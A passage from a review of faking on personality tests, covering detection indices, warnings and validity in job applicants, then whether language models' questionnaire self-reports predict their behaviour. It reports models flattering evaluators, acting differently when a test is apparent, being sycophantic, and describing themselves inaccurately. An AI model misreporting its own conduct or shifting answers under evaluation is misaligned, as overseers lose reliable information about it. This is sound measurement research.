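If nobody faked, the correction would remove *r*² of the variation in scores, here 16%, and all of it would be real. The corrected scores would correlate with the original ones at √(1 − *r*²), or 0.92. This loss is modest, but the employer benefits from the correction only if the desirability scale also tracks how much each person fakes, and apparently it doesn't do this well enough. Hogrefe reports that corrections either left the prediction of job performance unchanged or made it worse. Vidotto, Anselmi and colleagues (2018), in *Using Overt and Covert Items in Self-Report Personality Tests*, also conclude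 from earlier research that correcting for desirability doesn't make scores more valid.

### Claims to know invented things

An overclaiming questionnaire asks people how familiar they are with a list of terms, some of which don't exist. "Choraline", for instance, sounds like a chemical but is invented. Suppose an applicant claims to know 70% of the real terms and 40% of the invented ones. A simple scoring method uses the 30-point difference to measure knowledge and the 40% to measure exaggeration.

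Asking about invented terms avoids the main weakness of lie scales, because no one can honestly claim to know a term that doesn't exist. But it assumes that people who exaggerate their knowledge also exaggerate their personality. Feeney found that invented items were ineffective at identifying applicant faking. Applicants may see a difference between the two kinds of exaggeration, since an interviewer could ask what choraline is but can't easily check whether someone likes order. Hogrefe adds that people with higher cognitive ability tend to have higher exaggeration scores, so the index could penalize able candidates.

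### Unusual patterns of answers

Faking tends to make unrelated traits look related. Calmness and orderliness, for example, are only loosely connected in people who answer honestly, but a faker raises both. A covariance index measures this pattern. It takes pairs of items from different scales, expresses each answer in standard deviations from the average, multiplies the two, and averages the products over many pairs. Someone who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on a calmness item and 1.2 above on an orderliness item gets 1.8 for that pair.

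A person who really is calm and orderly gets the same 1.8. Correlated answers can show that a group contains fakers, because few groups consist mainly of people who are good at everything, but they are weak evidence about any one member. Feeney tested two covariance indices, and neither predicted applicant faking or was related to any other measure of it.

Two other pattern indices did better in the same comparison. One counts how often a respondent gives the most extreme desirable answer, the pattern behind the coaching rumor at the retail chain. The other is based on idiosyncratic answers, which are common among fakers and rare among honest people. Feeney recommends using several indices together.

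Vidotto and colleagues compared obvious items with disguised ones. Their questionnaire measured alexithymia, difficulty recognizing and expressing one's own emotions. They chose alexithymia because few people know about it. Twenty-four psychotherapists judged 21 items to be obvious, such as "I clearly recognize the emotions I feel", and 6 to be disguised, such as "My physical sensations confuse me". All 267 students imagined applying for an attractive job, but only some read that the ideal candidate was emotionally detached.

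The students who read this faked both the obvious and the disguised items in the required direction, but faked the obvious ones more. The researchers then estimated each person's alexithymia twice, once from each kind of item. More than half of the fakers had a significantly larger gap between the two estimates than the comparison group. The index is promising because it compares people with themselves and doesn't penalize a high score in itself. But it needs items that people can't see through, and it's hard to imagine many of those for conscientiousness.

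### Machine learning on individual items

Researchers can also train an algorithm on many sets of answers labeled as honest or faked, so that it learns how much weight to give each item. Röhner and colleagues report that such methods have detected faking with high accuracy. These methods can use differences that are lost in a total score, as when two people raise their scores equally by faking different items.

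Labels are hard to get, since researchers usually know who faked only because they told some participants to. An algorithm trained on these labels learns what instructed faking looks like, but real applicants fake less and more selectively. The result on self-monitoring raises another problem. If different kinds of people fake different items, an algorithm trained mainly on one kind may miss the others. Röhner and colleagues conclude that no existing method avoids misclassifying people.

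### Response times

Fakers might answer quickly because they don't have to think about themselves, or slowly because they have to work out what the employer wants. Earlier studies found both. Seitz and Ulitzsch think speed depends on how a person fakes, and that a person may switch strategies from one item to the next. Their statistical model allows three strategies: answering honestly, thinking of an honest answer and then improving it, and ignoring one's own personality to choose whatever looks best.

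They applied the model to 1,824 applicants for police training in Germany, who had answered 31 items on emotional stability, extraversion and conscientiousness. Each item was on its own page, so the software could time every answer. In a separate study, 74 people had rated how desirable each answer option would look in such an application, because on some items the middle of the scale looks better than the end.

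The model estimates the strategy behind each answer from how common that answer and its response time are under each strategy. Suppose that, of 1,000 applicants answering an item, 500 answer honestly, 250 edit their answer and 250 purely fake it, and that 20%, 50% and 80% of these groups, respectively, choose a 7. Then 100 honest applicants, 125 editors and 200 pure fakers choose a 7, so an applicant who chose it has a 47% chance of being a pure faker. If the applicant also answered quickly, and quick answers are twice as common among pure fakers as in the other groups, the chance rises to 64%.

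| Strategy | Estimated share of answers | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 48.6% | 5.86 seconds |
| Honest answer, then edited | 25.9% | 6.50 seconds |
| Pure faking | 25.5% | 4.74 seconds |

Pure fakers were faster than honest respondents by 1.12 seconds, but answers within each group typically differed from the group's median by 2 to 3 seconds. A simple time cutoff would therefore flag many quick but honest people as fakers. It would also miss people who edit their answers, who were the slowest. They were slowest partly because Seitz and Ulitzsch required edited answers to take longer than honest ones, but they did not require either honest answers or pure faking to be faster.

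In simulated data, where the true strategy was known, the model classified 63.3% of individual answers correctly, compared with 58.5% when response times were left out. If the simulated shares resembled those in the table, calling every answer honest would have been right about 49% of the time. Seitz and Ulitzsch therefore advise against relying on individual answers and recommend using the overall pattern for a person or an item. The model classified 614 of the 1,824 applicants as honest on every item and only 17 as pure fakers throughout, so most of the applicants who faked seem to have done so only some of the time or to different degrees.

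### Warning applicants

A typical warning tells applicants that the test can detect faking and that anyone caught will be disqualified. In *Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests*, Moon, Daljeet and colleagues (2025) pooled 34 comparisons and found that warnings reduced faking by 0.31 standard deviations on average. If faking raises scores by 0.70 standard deviations, as in some of the laboratory studies described earlier, a warning would remove a little under half of the increase.

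Warnings designed to reduce people's ability, motivation and opportunity to fake worked best, with an average effect of 0.36. But effects varied widely, and Moon and colleagues expect every type of warning to fail in some settings. Warnings worked least well in real recruitment and with people other than university students, the conditions in which employers would use them.

Feeney tested three new messages in each of two experiments. None worked in the first. In the second, with Canadian military recruits, the only message that helped was a warning that reference checks and checks within the test could expose faking. This suggests that a warning has to make detection seem likely. Such warnings also create an ethical problem, because they tell test-takers that faking can be detected, and the indices described above can't detect it reliably.

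A warning can lower scores without making them more honest. For example, an orderly applicant who would have marked 5 may mark 4 to avoid suspicion. *Warning Against Faking*, a three-study dissertation, found that reduced motivation to do well did not fully explain why warnings lowered scores. Vidotto and colleagues mention that people may distort their answers by trying too hard not to look like fakers, and that scores may come to depend more on cognitive ability.

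Warnings can also address chatbot use. In the 2024 survey discussed earlier, Robie, Wingate and colleagues showed some applicants one of three statements. One was about the consequences of using generative AI, one educated applicants about it, and one gave reasons against using it. Applicants who saw any of the three reported less use than those who saw none, and there was limited evidence that the statement about consequences worked best. In the 2025 survey, the researchers tested only that statement, and it again reduced reported use. It did not change applicants' reactions to the test or AI users' reasons for using AI.

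The surveys relied on applicants' admissions, and reading about the consequences gives applicants an extra reason to deny using a chatbot. Some of the reduction may therefore reflect fewer admissions rather than less chatbot use, and the study can't separate the two.

### Can ChatGPT outscore people without detection?

ChatGPT did not consistently outscore working adults in the experiments by Robie, Phillips and colleagues discussed earlier, at least without coaching. The experiments also tested two of these faking indices, an impression management scale in one and an overclaiming questionnaire in the other. Both the adults and ChatGPT received a job description and instructions to make the best possible impression. Some respondents also received coaching, which here meant being told that the test contained a measure to detect faking.

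Coaching hardly lowered impression management scores for either group. It did lower ChatGPT's overclaiming, and according to Hogrefe the model then no longer differed meaningfully from the human fakers. Being told about the overclaiming questionnaire can therefore make a model less conspicuous on it, but the experiments don't show that a model can reliably outscore people and also escape detection.

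These comparisons also can't show how many honest applicants the indices would flag, because everyone in them was faking. An index that gives ChatGPT and human fakers the same score might flag both or neither.

Employers may learn more from how an applicant uses the computer. Hogrefe suggests recording long pauses and switches to other browser tabs, since someone who copies items into a chatbot has to leave the test page. Hogrefe has a commercial interest in this method because its own testing software records such events, but it also warns that the events don't prove anything. An applicant may switch tabs to look up a word, and someone who uses a chatbot on a second device may never leave the page. An AI agent that completes the whole test may leave different traces.

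### What the indices measure in a model

These indices have a different meaning when the respondent is a model. Lie scales are based on the assumption that nobody is perfect in small matters, but a chatbot that agrees with "I have never stolen anything" may be answering accurately. In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) gave GPT-3.5 several such scales after asking it to pretend not to be an AI. Its impression management scores were high by human standards. A version without the usual safety training scored 0, which fits the idea that training for pleasant replies raises the score. When Speed asked GPT-3.5 what it was doing, it sometimes replied that it had created a persona based on positive human traits.

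On another test, the MMPI-2, GPT-3.5 got the lowest possible score on the lie scale, suggesting that it wasn't faking. But it had answered "true" to 77% of this clinical questionnaire's 567 true-or-false statements, and the lie scale gives points only for answering "false" to common faults. A tendency to agree therefore lowered the score, whether or not the model was faking. Results also changed over time. A third lie scale, part of a self-esteem questionnaire, flagged GPT-3.5 in two of four ordinary administrations within six weeks. Today's models are far more capable, but the MMPI-2 lie scale's scoring would mislead researchers about any model that tends to agree.

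Converting a model's score to a human scale causes another difficulty. The MMPI reports T-scores,

*T* = 50 + 10(*x* − *μ*)/*σ*

where *x* is the respondent's raw score, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of a comparison group. Suppose a model gets 8 points on a scale where people average 4 and models average 7, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. Its T-score is 70 compared with people, which looks suspicious, and 55 compared with models, which looks ordinary.

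In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) found such large differences between human and model averages that they calculated new norms from the answers of 41 models. These norms make it easier to see which model is unusual, but they hide any bias that all the models share. The models were also playing invented characters, many described as depressed, angry or obsessive, so a score of 50 is the average for those characters.

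The MMPI's checks on response quality were more useful. Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded one small model, Falcon-7B Instruct, because it answered "true" to 96% of the statements. The other scales were also unreliable for models that often contradicted themselves on pairs of similar statements. These checks work fairly well on language models because they don't depend on a theory about motives. They detect profiles that are unusable for any purpose, rather than faking.

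A language model that claims to know the invented term choraline may be hallucinating (presenting invented facts as real) rather than faking. Speed dropped the overclaiming questionnaire after GPT-3.5 twice got a perfect score on it. Those scores show that the model could tell real terms from invented ones, but they are poor evidence that its self-descriptions were modest.

Covariance indices would probably flag far too many models as faking. Meyer and colleagues found that most of the variation between models comes from a general tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, which makes answers to unrelated items correlate even without faking.

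Response time can't be interpreted in models as it is in people, because it depends on the hardware, the number of other users and the length of the text the model produces. A closer equivalent might be how much a model writes before answering, since many current models work through a problem in text first. Vasiliuk and colleagues found that the length of models' responses correlated strongly with their scores on the MMPI's defensiveness scale, which is meant to detect guarded answers in people. But this correlation is between models, so differences in training may explain it. Researchers could test whether length indicates faking by comparing how much text one model writes before honest and faked answers to the same items.

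Training an algorithm to detect faking should be easier with language models than with people, because researchers can produce any number of labeled answers. But the algorithm may only learn to recognize the effect of one instruction on a few models. A fair test would use models and instruction wordings that were absent from the training data. Researchers also can't use a base rate in the usual way. If every run of a model gives nearly the same answers, an index will flag almost all of the runs or almost none, and researchers can't treat 1,000 runs as 1,000 separate applicants.

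### Comparing a model with itself

Comparing the same model's answers under different conditions avoids the need for human norms. Okada and colleagues did this with honest and fake-good instructions. The comparison measures how far a model's scores can move, but it is weak evidence of how candid the answers were under the honest instructions. If a model averages 6.7 out of 7 when told to be honest and 6.9 when told to look good, the small difference could mean that the model resists the instruction to fake or that its "honest" answers were already nearly as flattering as the scale allows.

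Popa and colleagues compared prompts that promised privacy with prompts that implied an evaluation, and examined individual items as well as averages. Each model chose a response to about 1,000 everyday situations per trait, and the researchers coded the choice as showing the dark trait or not. They then counted the items on which the model changed its choice. If *a* is the number of changes toward the trait and *b* the number away from it, their index of direction simplifies to

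*Q* = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + 1)

*Q* has to be read together with the size of the change and a significance test, and Popa and colleagues report all three. If the evaluation prompt causes 20 changes toward narcissism and 60 away from it, *Q* is −0.49 and the score falls by 4 percentage points, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 2 changes toward narcissism and 6 away from it, *Q* is almost the same, at −0.44, but the score falls by only 0.4 percentage points and chance could easily explain the difference.

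Researchers can also compare formats, as Vidotto and colleagues did with obvious and disguised items. A model might rate itself as very modest but choose boastful responses to described situations. This inconsistency alone isn't evidence of faking, because scores can differ between formats for other reasons, as when extraversion scores fell after Li, Shi and colleagues switched to forced choice. Disguised items may also do little to hide what they measure from a model trained on the research about them.

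The simplest remedy would be to tell the model to answer honestly. Neither of these experiments can show whether that helps, because neither included a prompt without any such instruction. Okada and colleagues asked for either honesty or a good impression, and the baseline prompt used by Popa and colleagues already said that nobody would judge the answers. A better test would compare the same items under three prompts: one with no instruction, one with a request for honesty and one with a warning about detection. The warning could make the answers more flattering, because it would reveal that the items belong to a personality test, and Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave more flattering answers when this was apparent.

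None of these comparisons can identify a model whose favorable answers are accurate. Developers train assistants to be patient, considerate and calm, and an assistant that really is patient with rude users should say so on a questionnaire, under every instruction and in every format. A model that had only learned which answers people like would give the same answers. An index that flagged the patient assistant would make the same mistake as the lie scale that flags Nora. To tell the two models apart, a researcher has to observe how they treat rude users.

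## Whether scores still predict behaviour

Employers can also check a questionnaire against behavior by comparing people's scores with their later job performance. The correlation between test scores and an outcome outside the test, such as a supervisor's performance rating, is called criterion validity. Personnel psychologists agree that applicants raise their scores, but disagree about whether this makes the scores worse at predicting performance and whether good prediction would make faking acceptable.

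### The dispute over faking and prediction

Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss argued in a 1996 meta-analysis that concern about socially desirable responding was misplaced. Personality scores predicted job performance about as well after they statistically controlled for scores on desirability scales. This offers limited reassurance about faking, because those scales mostly measure real personality, and controlling for them leaves most of the faking in place.

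Other studies have had mixed results. *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007) reports a discussion among five former editors of the field's two main journals. One of them, Michael Campion, had found 18 studies of whether faking affects criterion validity. Eight found an effect and ten did not. This count is crude, because a study too small to detect an effect is counted as finding none. The paper concludes that faking can't be avoided and is perhaps not the issue, because personality tests predict job performance so poorly in any case.

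Some of the editors even defended faking. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, quote John Hollenbeck's example of Disney employees, who have to keep smiling while children stomp on their feet. An applicant who can't fake a questionnaire may find that hard. Kevin Murphy was more concerned about applicants who fail to fake, since they may not recognize what a situation demands.

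Robert Hogan and his colleagues, whose study of rejected applicants found stable scores, base this view on the theory that people constantly manage their reputations, at work as well as on tests, and that the same social skill helps with both. Tett and Simonet cite some evidence for the theory. Ingold and colleagues found in 2015 that people who faked more got better performance ratings from their supervisors, and Tull found in 1998 that faking went with better sales performance. But a 2020 study by Watts and colleagues found no relation between impression management and retail sales.

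Tett and Simonet think faking is bad even when it improves prediction. They imagine an employer who uses a conscientiousness test to hire wedding planners. If the scores predict performance only because shrewd applicants guess the right answers, the employer has an indirect test of shrewdness and still doesn't know who is conscientious. A test of job knowledge would measure the useful skill better. Dishonesty may also continue after hiring. They cite a 2011 study by Peterson and colleagues in which people who faked more on a conscientiousness scale also behaved worse at work.

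Faked scores could correlate with supervisors' ratings without predicting how much work gets done. A rating is partly an impression, and someone who is good at impressing a test user may also be good at appearing busy when a supervisor is watching.

### Validity at low and high stakes

*Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen, Tett and others, 2025) is a meta-analysis comparing the two settings. In unmatched studies, scores correlated with performance at 0.17 when little was at stake (8,883 people) and at 0.13 when people were applying for jobs (68,372 people). In matched studies, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.12. The researchers conclude that faking substantially reduces validity.

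The high-stakes estimate is nearly the same in both comparisons, but the low-stakes estimate differs, so the loss could be anywhere from about a quarter of the validity to more than half. Matched studies are in principle the better evidence, because fewer other differences can explain the gap. If an employer hired the top tenth of a large pool and scores followed a bell curve, the new employees would perform 0.47 standard deviations above the average applicant with a validity of 0.27, but only 0.21 above it with a validity of 0.12.

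Tett and Simonet cite a similar result from Jeong and colleagues (2017). Across four samples, the correlation between personality scores and performance averaged 0.28 among existing employees and 0.08 among applicants who got the job. Faking may not explain all of this difference. If an employer hires only high scorers, the scores of those hired vary less, which lowers the correlation even when everyone answers honestly.

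If faking is what lowers validity, forced-choice tests should predict outcomes better than ratings, because they are harder to fake. The evidence for this is mixed. A meta-analysis of matched questionnaires by Speer and colleagues found that the two formats had similar validity overall, but that forced choice did better when people were faking. In an experiment by Huber and colleagues, the forced-choice test resisted faking better than ratings did but predicted outcomes no better, according to HumRRO, the research institute where Huber works.

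The researchers suggest that faked ratings can stay valid by measuring something else, such as a person's idea of the ideal employee. Huber adds that scores can predict performance "even if those scores are largely fabrications". This supports both sides of the dispute, because faking does not necessarily stop scores from predicting performance, but a company that wants conscientious employees may end up hiring people who know how to appear conscientious.

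### How a correlation can survive while the hires change

Morgeson and colleagues mention two studies from the 1990s in which faking changed which applicants an employer would choose but did not change validity. The table uses eight invented applicants to show how this can happen. Applicants C, D, G and H each add 4 points to their honest scores, and the others add nothing.

| Applicant | Honest score | Score as applicant | Later performance |
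|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| H | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Among the eight applicants, honest scores and applicant scores both correlate with performance at 0.50. But an employer with two openings would hire A and B based on the honest scores, and C and D based on the applicant scores. Using the applicant scores would lower the new employees' average performance from 8 to 5, which is below the average for all eight applicants.

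The correlation holds up because it is calculated from all the applicants. Exaggeration puts weaker performers at the top, but it also moves G and H above E and F, who perform worse, and the two changes cancel out. An employer who hires only from the top is affected by the first change but not the second. Morgeson and colleagues note that faking causes more trouble when an employer accepts a smaller share of applicants.

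The example is extreme. In a large pool where performance rises evenly with scores, an equal correlation would also mean equal average performance among the new employees. The employer would lose little, and the harm would fall on honest applicants who missed out on the job.

### What an honest score would be for a model

Most psychologists assume that an applicant has some level of conscientiousness before the test, and that candid answers would roughly show it. A faked score is wrong because it differs from that level. It is much less clear what would make a language model's score wrong. Researchers have compared models' scores with the models' default answers, with a persona assigned in the prompt and with the models' behavior in tasks.

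A score can accurately describe the role a model is playing and still fail to predict its behaviour. Suppose a model rates itself 4.7 out of 5 on agreeableness by default. When told to play a grumpy clerk, it rates itself 1.8 but still treats customers politely. The 1.8 fits the clerk but is a poor guide to how the model treats customers. The 4.7 predicts that better, but the model may have given it only because assistants usually give agreeable answers.

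Default answers are a weak standard, since even changing the number of items in the prompt can shift them. Assigning a persona helps because the researcher then knows the right answer. Vasiliuk and colleagues used this standard for the MMPI. When they added a strong psychological bias to the prompt, large models' scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the test is valid for language models. Their result shows that the models can understand a role and answer in it, which is what matters for building game characters or simulated survey respondents, but it doesn't show how the models act without the role.

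*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) argues that behavior should be the standard, because psychologists define personality as something they infer from a pattern of behavior. Behavior is also what matters to anyone deciding whether to deploy a model. A questionnaire is then useful only if it predicts behavior with less effort than observing it directly would take.

### Personas that shape both the test and the text

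The most favourable evidence comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), a study of 18 models later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. To test behaviour, the researchers wrote 2,250 prompts, each setting one Big Five trait to one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 2-Chat 70B, answered a 300-item questionnaire and wrote social media posts under these prompts. Software then rated the personality expressed in the posts.

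Questionnaire scores and ratings of the posts correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. But the same prompt, such as an instruction to be extremely talkative, shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts, so the two would agree even if nothing else connected them. If the assigned trait level correlates at 0.90 with the questionnaire score and at 0.75 with the posts, the prompt alone produces a correlation of about 0.68 (0.90 × 0.75). These numbers are realistic, since the correlations between assigned levels and posts averaged 0.68 to 0.82 per model.

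The study therefore shows that a questionnaire can check whether a persona has shaped a model's writing, but not that a model's ordinary self-description predicts its ordinary conduct. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García similarly warns that a chatbot can call itself very agreeable and still act aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts.

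### Self-descriptions and behavior in tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues gave 12 models personality questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology experiments. One task was a card game in which the model decided how many cards to turn over, and each card could bring a gain or a large loss. Other tasks tested whether the model made stereotyped associations, whether its confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it was sycophantic, measured by whether it dropped its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

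About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, well above the 5% or so expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant links went in the direction found in people, about what chance would produce. Qwen3 235B was the only model that clearly beat chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction. Assigning a persona didn't help much either. Models told to be agreeable described themselves as far more agreeable but gave in to users barely more often.

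These results could be due to the questionnaire as much as to the models. Broad traits predict particular actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, addressed this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* by asking 11 models about their attitudes and intentions toward the specific task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully. In people, stated intentions of this kind correlate with behavior at around 0.47.

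For each model, the researchers correlated self-reports with behavior across about 54 runs with different settings. The model did the task in the same conversation as the questionnaire in some runs and in a new one in others. The last column shows how closely its behavior corresponded between the two kinds of conversation.

| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Consistency of behavior |
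|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour on the first three tasks about as well as they do in people, while the best Big Five trait had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.07. Much of the specific questions' predictive power may come from the model staying consistent with earlier answers in the prompt, since the correlation for sycophancy vanished once the model couldn't see them. Tests in separate conversations are more relevant because people don't normally give a chatbot a questionnaire before asking for help.

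Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations, at about 0.65 each. For Qwen 235B, the best performer in the earlier study, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. For stereotypes, the relationship is stable but reversed. A model that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. A researcher who knew this could use the score, but anyone who took the answers at face value would be misled.

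### Questions written for language models

These correlations compare runs of one model. A company choosing between models needs to know whether a model that describes itself as more cautious than the others also behaves more cautiously. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with items about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered 300 items 30 times.

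The answers formed five scales. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them on the same five qualities, and three AI models rated all of them. The table shows the correlations across models.

| Quality | Self-description and people's ratings | AI judges' and people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user, engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
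| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles, disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| **Average** | **0.09** | **0.51** |

People and AI judges agreed fairly well about how guarded each model was, so there was a consistent difference to predict, but the models' self-descriptions didn't predict it. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Self-descriptions predicted verbosity best, perhaps because it is easy to observe and carries little praise or blame. But with only 25 models, the true correlation for verbosity could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. The average correlation of 0.09 is more certain, with an upper limit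 of 0.18.

On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated with the AI judges' ratings at 0.53, much more strongly than with people's ratings. A developer who validated a questionnaire only against AI judges might therefore think it worked. Contreras treats the result as suggestive because it rests on one comparison that barely reached statistical significance.

Studies of other qualities reach similar conclusions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire items into statements about the advice a model gives, then asked 25 models for advice in more than 2,200 scenarios. Models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended the impulsive option. The researchers had told them to commit to one course of action, so their advice may be more balanced when they are free to hedge. *Do Psychometric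 Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found weak or negative correlations between models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality and their behavior in related tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled recommendation letters for women with words about warmth and generosity.

### Whether the human trait structure holds

Adding up item responses into a trait score makes sense only if the items measure the same trait. People who agree with one extraversion item tend to agree with the others and to disagree with the reverse-keyed ones, and the items for the five traits form fairly separate clusters. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together.

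Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ran this check on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Factor analysis needs answers that vary, and the models' default answers hardly did, so the researchers had each model answer a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different personas. None of the models reproduced the five clusters. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. After reverse-scoring, their scores on the two kinds of item differed by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale, compared with close to zero for the average person.

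Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently the items on a scale go together, would not have revealed the problem. Alpha was 0.94 for Llama 2 when it could see its earlier answers, and 0.87 for people. But the five-trait model fitted Llama 2's answers very badly, scoring 0.32 on an index where researchers want at least 0.95. The fit was also below that threshold for people, at 0.71, and for GPT-4, at 0.58, so GPT-4 differed from people much less than Llama 2 did.

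Those models are old, and the result may not hold for current ones. Contreras's study of models from early 2026 offers some indirect evidence. Its items formed consistent scales, with alphas of at least 0.93, but none of the scales corresponded reliably to a Big Five trait. The largest, responsiveness, drew on almost every topic in the questionnaire and looks like a general "good assistant" factor. The scales didn't predict behavior either, despite their high consistency.

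### Why removing desirability bias is not enough

If socially desirable responding raised every model's score by the same amount, say 0.9 points, removing it would lower the average score but leave every correlation between scores and behaviour unchanged.

If the bias differs between models, removing it can help, but only in proportion to what is left. Let *q* be the share of the variation in scores that comes from bias, and suppose that the bias is unrelated to behavior and to the rest of the score. Then

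correlation after removal = correlation before / √(1 − *q*)

If bias made up 40% of the variation in scores (*q* = 0.40), removing it would raise a correlation of 0.40 to 0.52, a useful gain. Contreras's average of 0.09 would rise to only 0.12, and to no more than 0.18 even if bias made up three-quarters of the variation. Removing bias can only strengthen a correlation that already exists. The experiment by Huber and colleagues similarly found that forced choice reduced faking in people without improving prediction.

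The bias may also be related to behaviour, as with the assistant that describes itself as patient and is patient. Removing the flattering part of its answers would then remove some information about how it behaves.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models show the same traits when desirable answers are harder to spot. They gave eight open models two Big Five questionnaires and measured the probability each model assigned to prewritten replies to real users' questions. Earlier research had linked these replies to traits by asking people how well each one matched their own thinking. The two questionnaires ranked a model's traits similarly, with an average correlation of 0.77, but rankings based on the replies had average correlations of only 0.26 and 0.11 with the questionnaires. These averages are rough because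 each ranking contains only five traits, and results for single models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90.

The researchers then rewrote the questionnaire items to make it less obvious what they measured, and the models' answers to items on the same trait became less consistent. If the desirable answers had been hiding a stable disposition, one would expect the answers to stay consistent. But the subtler items may be poorer measures, so this result doesn't prove that the models have no such disposition.

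A questionnaire could be free of desirability bias and recover every assigned profile, as Okada and colleagues wanted from their matched pairs, and still not predict what the model does. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave their models personas, self-reports became more stable between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But for the nine models whose self-reports had failed to predict behaviour across conversations, the self-reports still failed to predict it with personas.

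To validate a model's score, researchers therefore have to observe the model's behavior separately from the questionnaire, as they do with applicants. Contreras estimates that they would also need about 50 models to confirm a correlation of 0.40, twice as many as the study had. Models from the same developer share so much training that they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.
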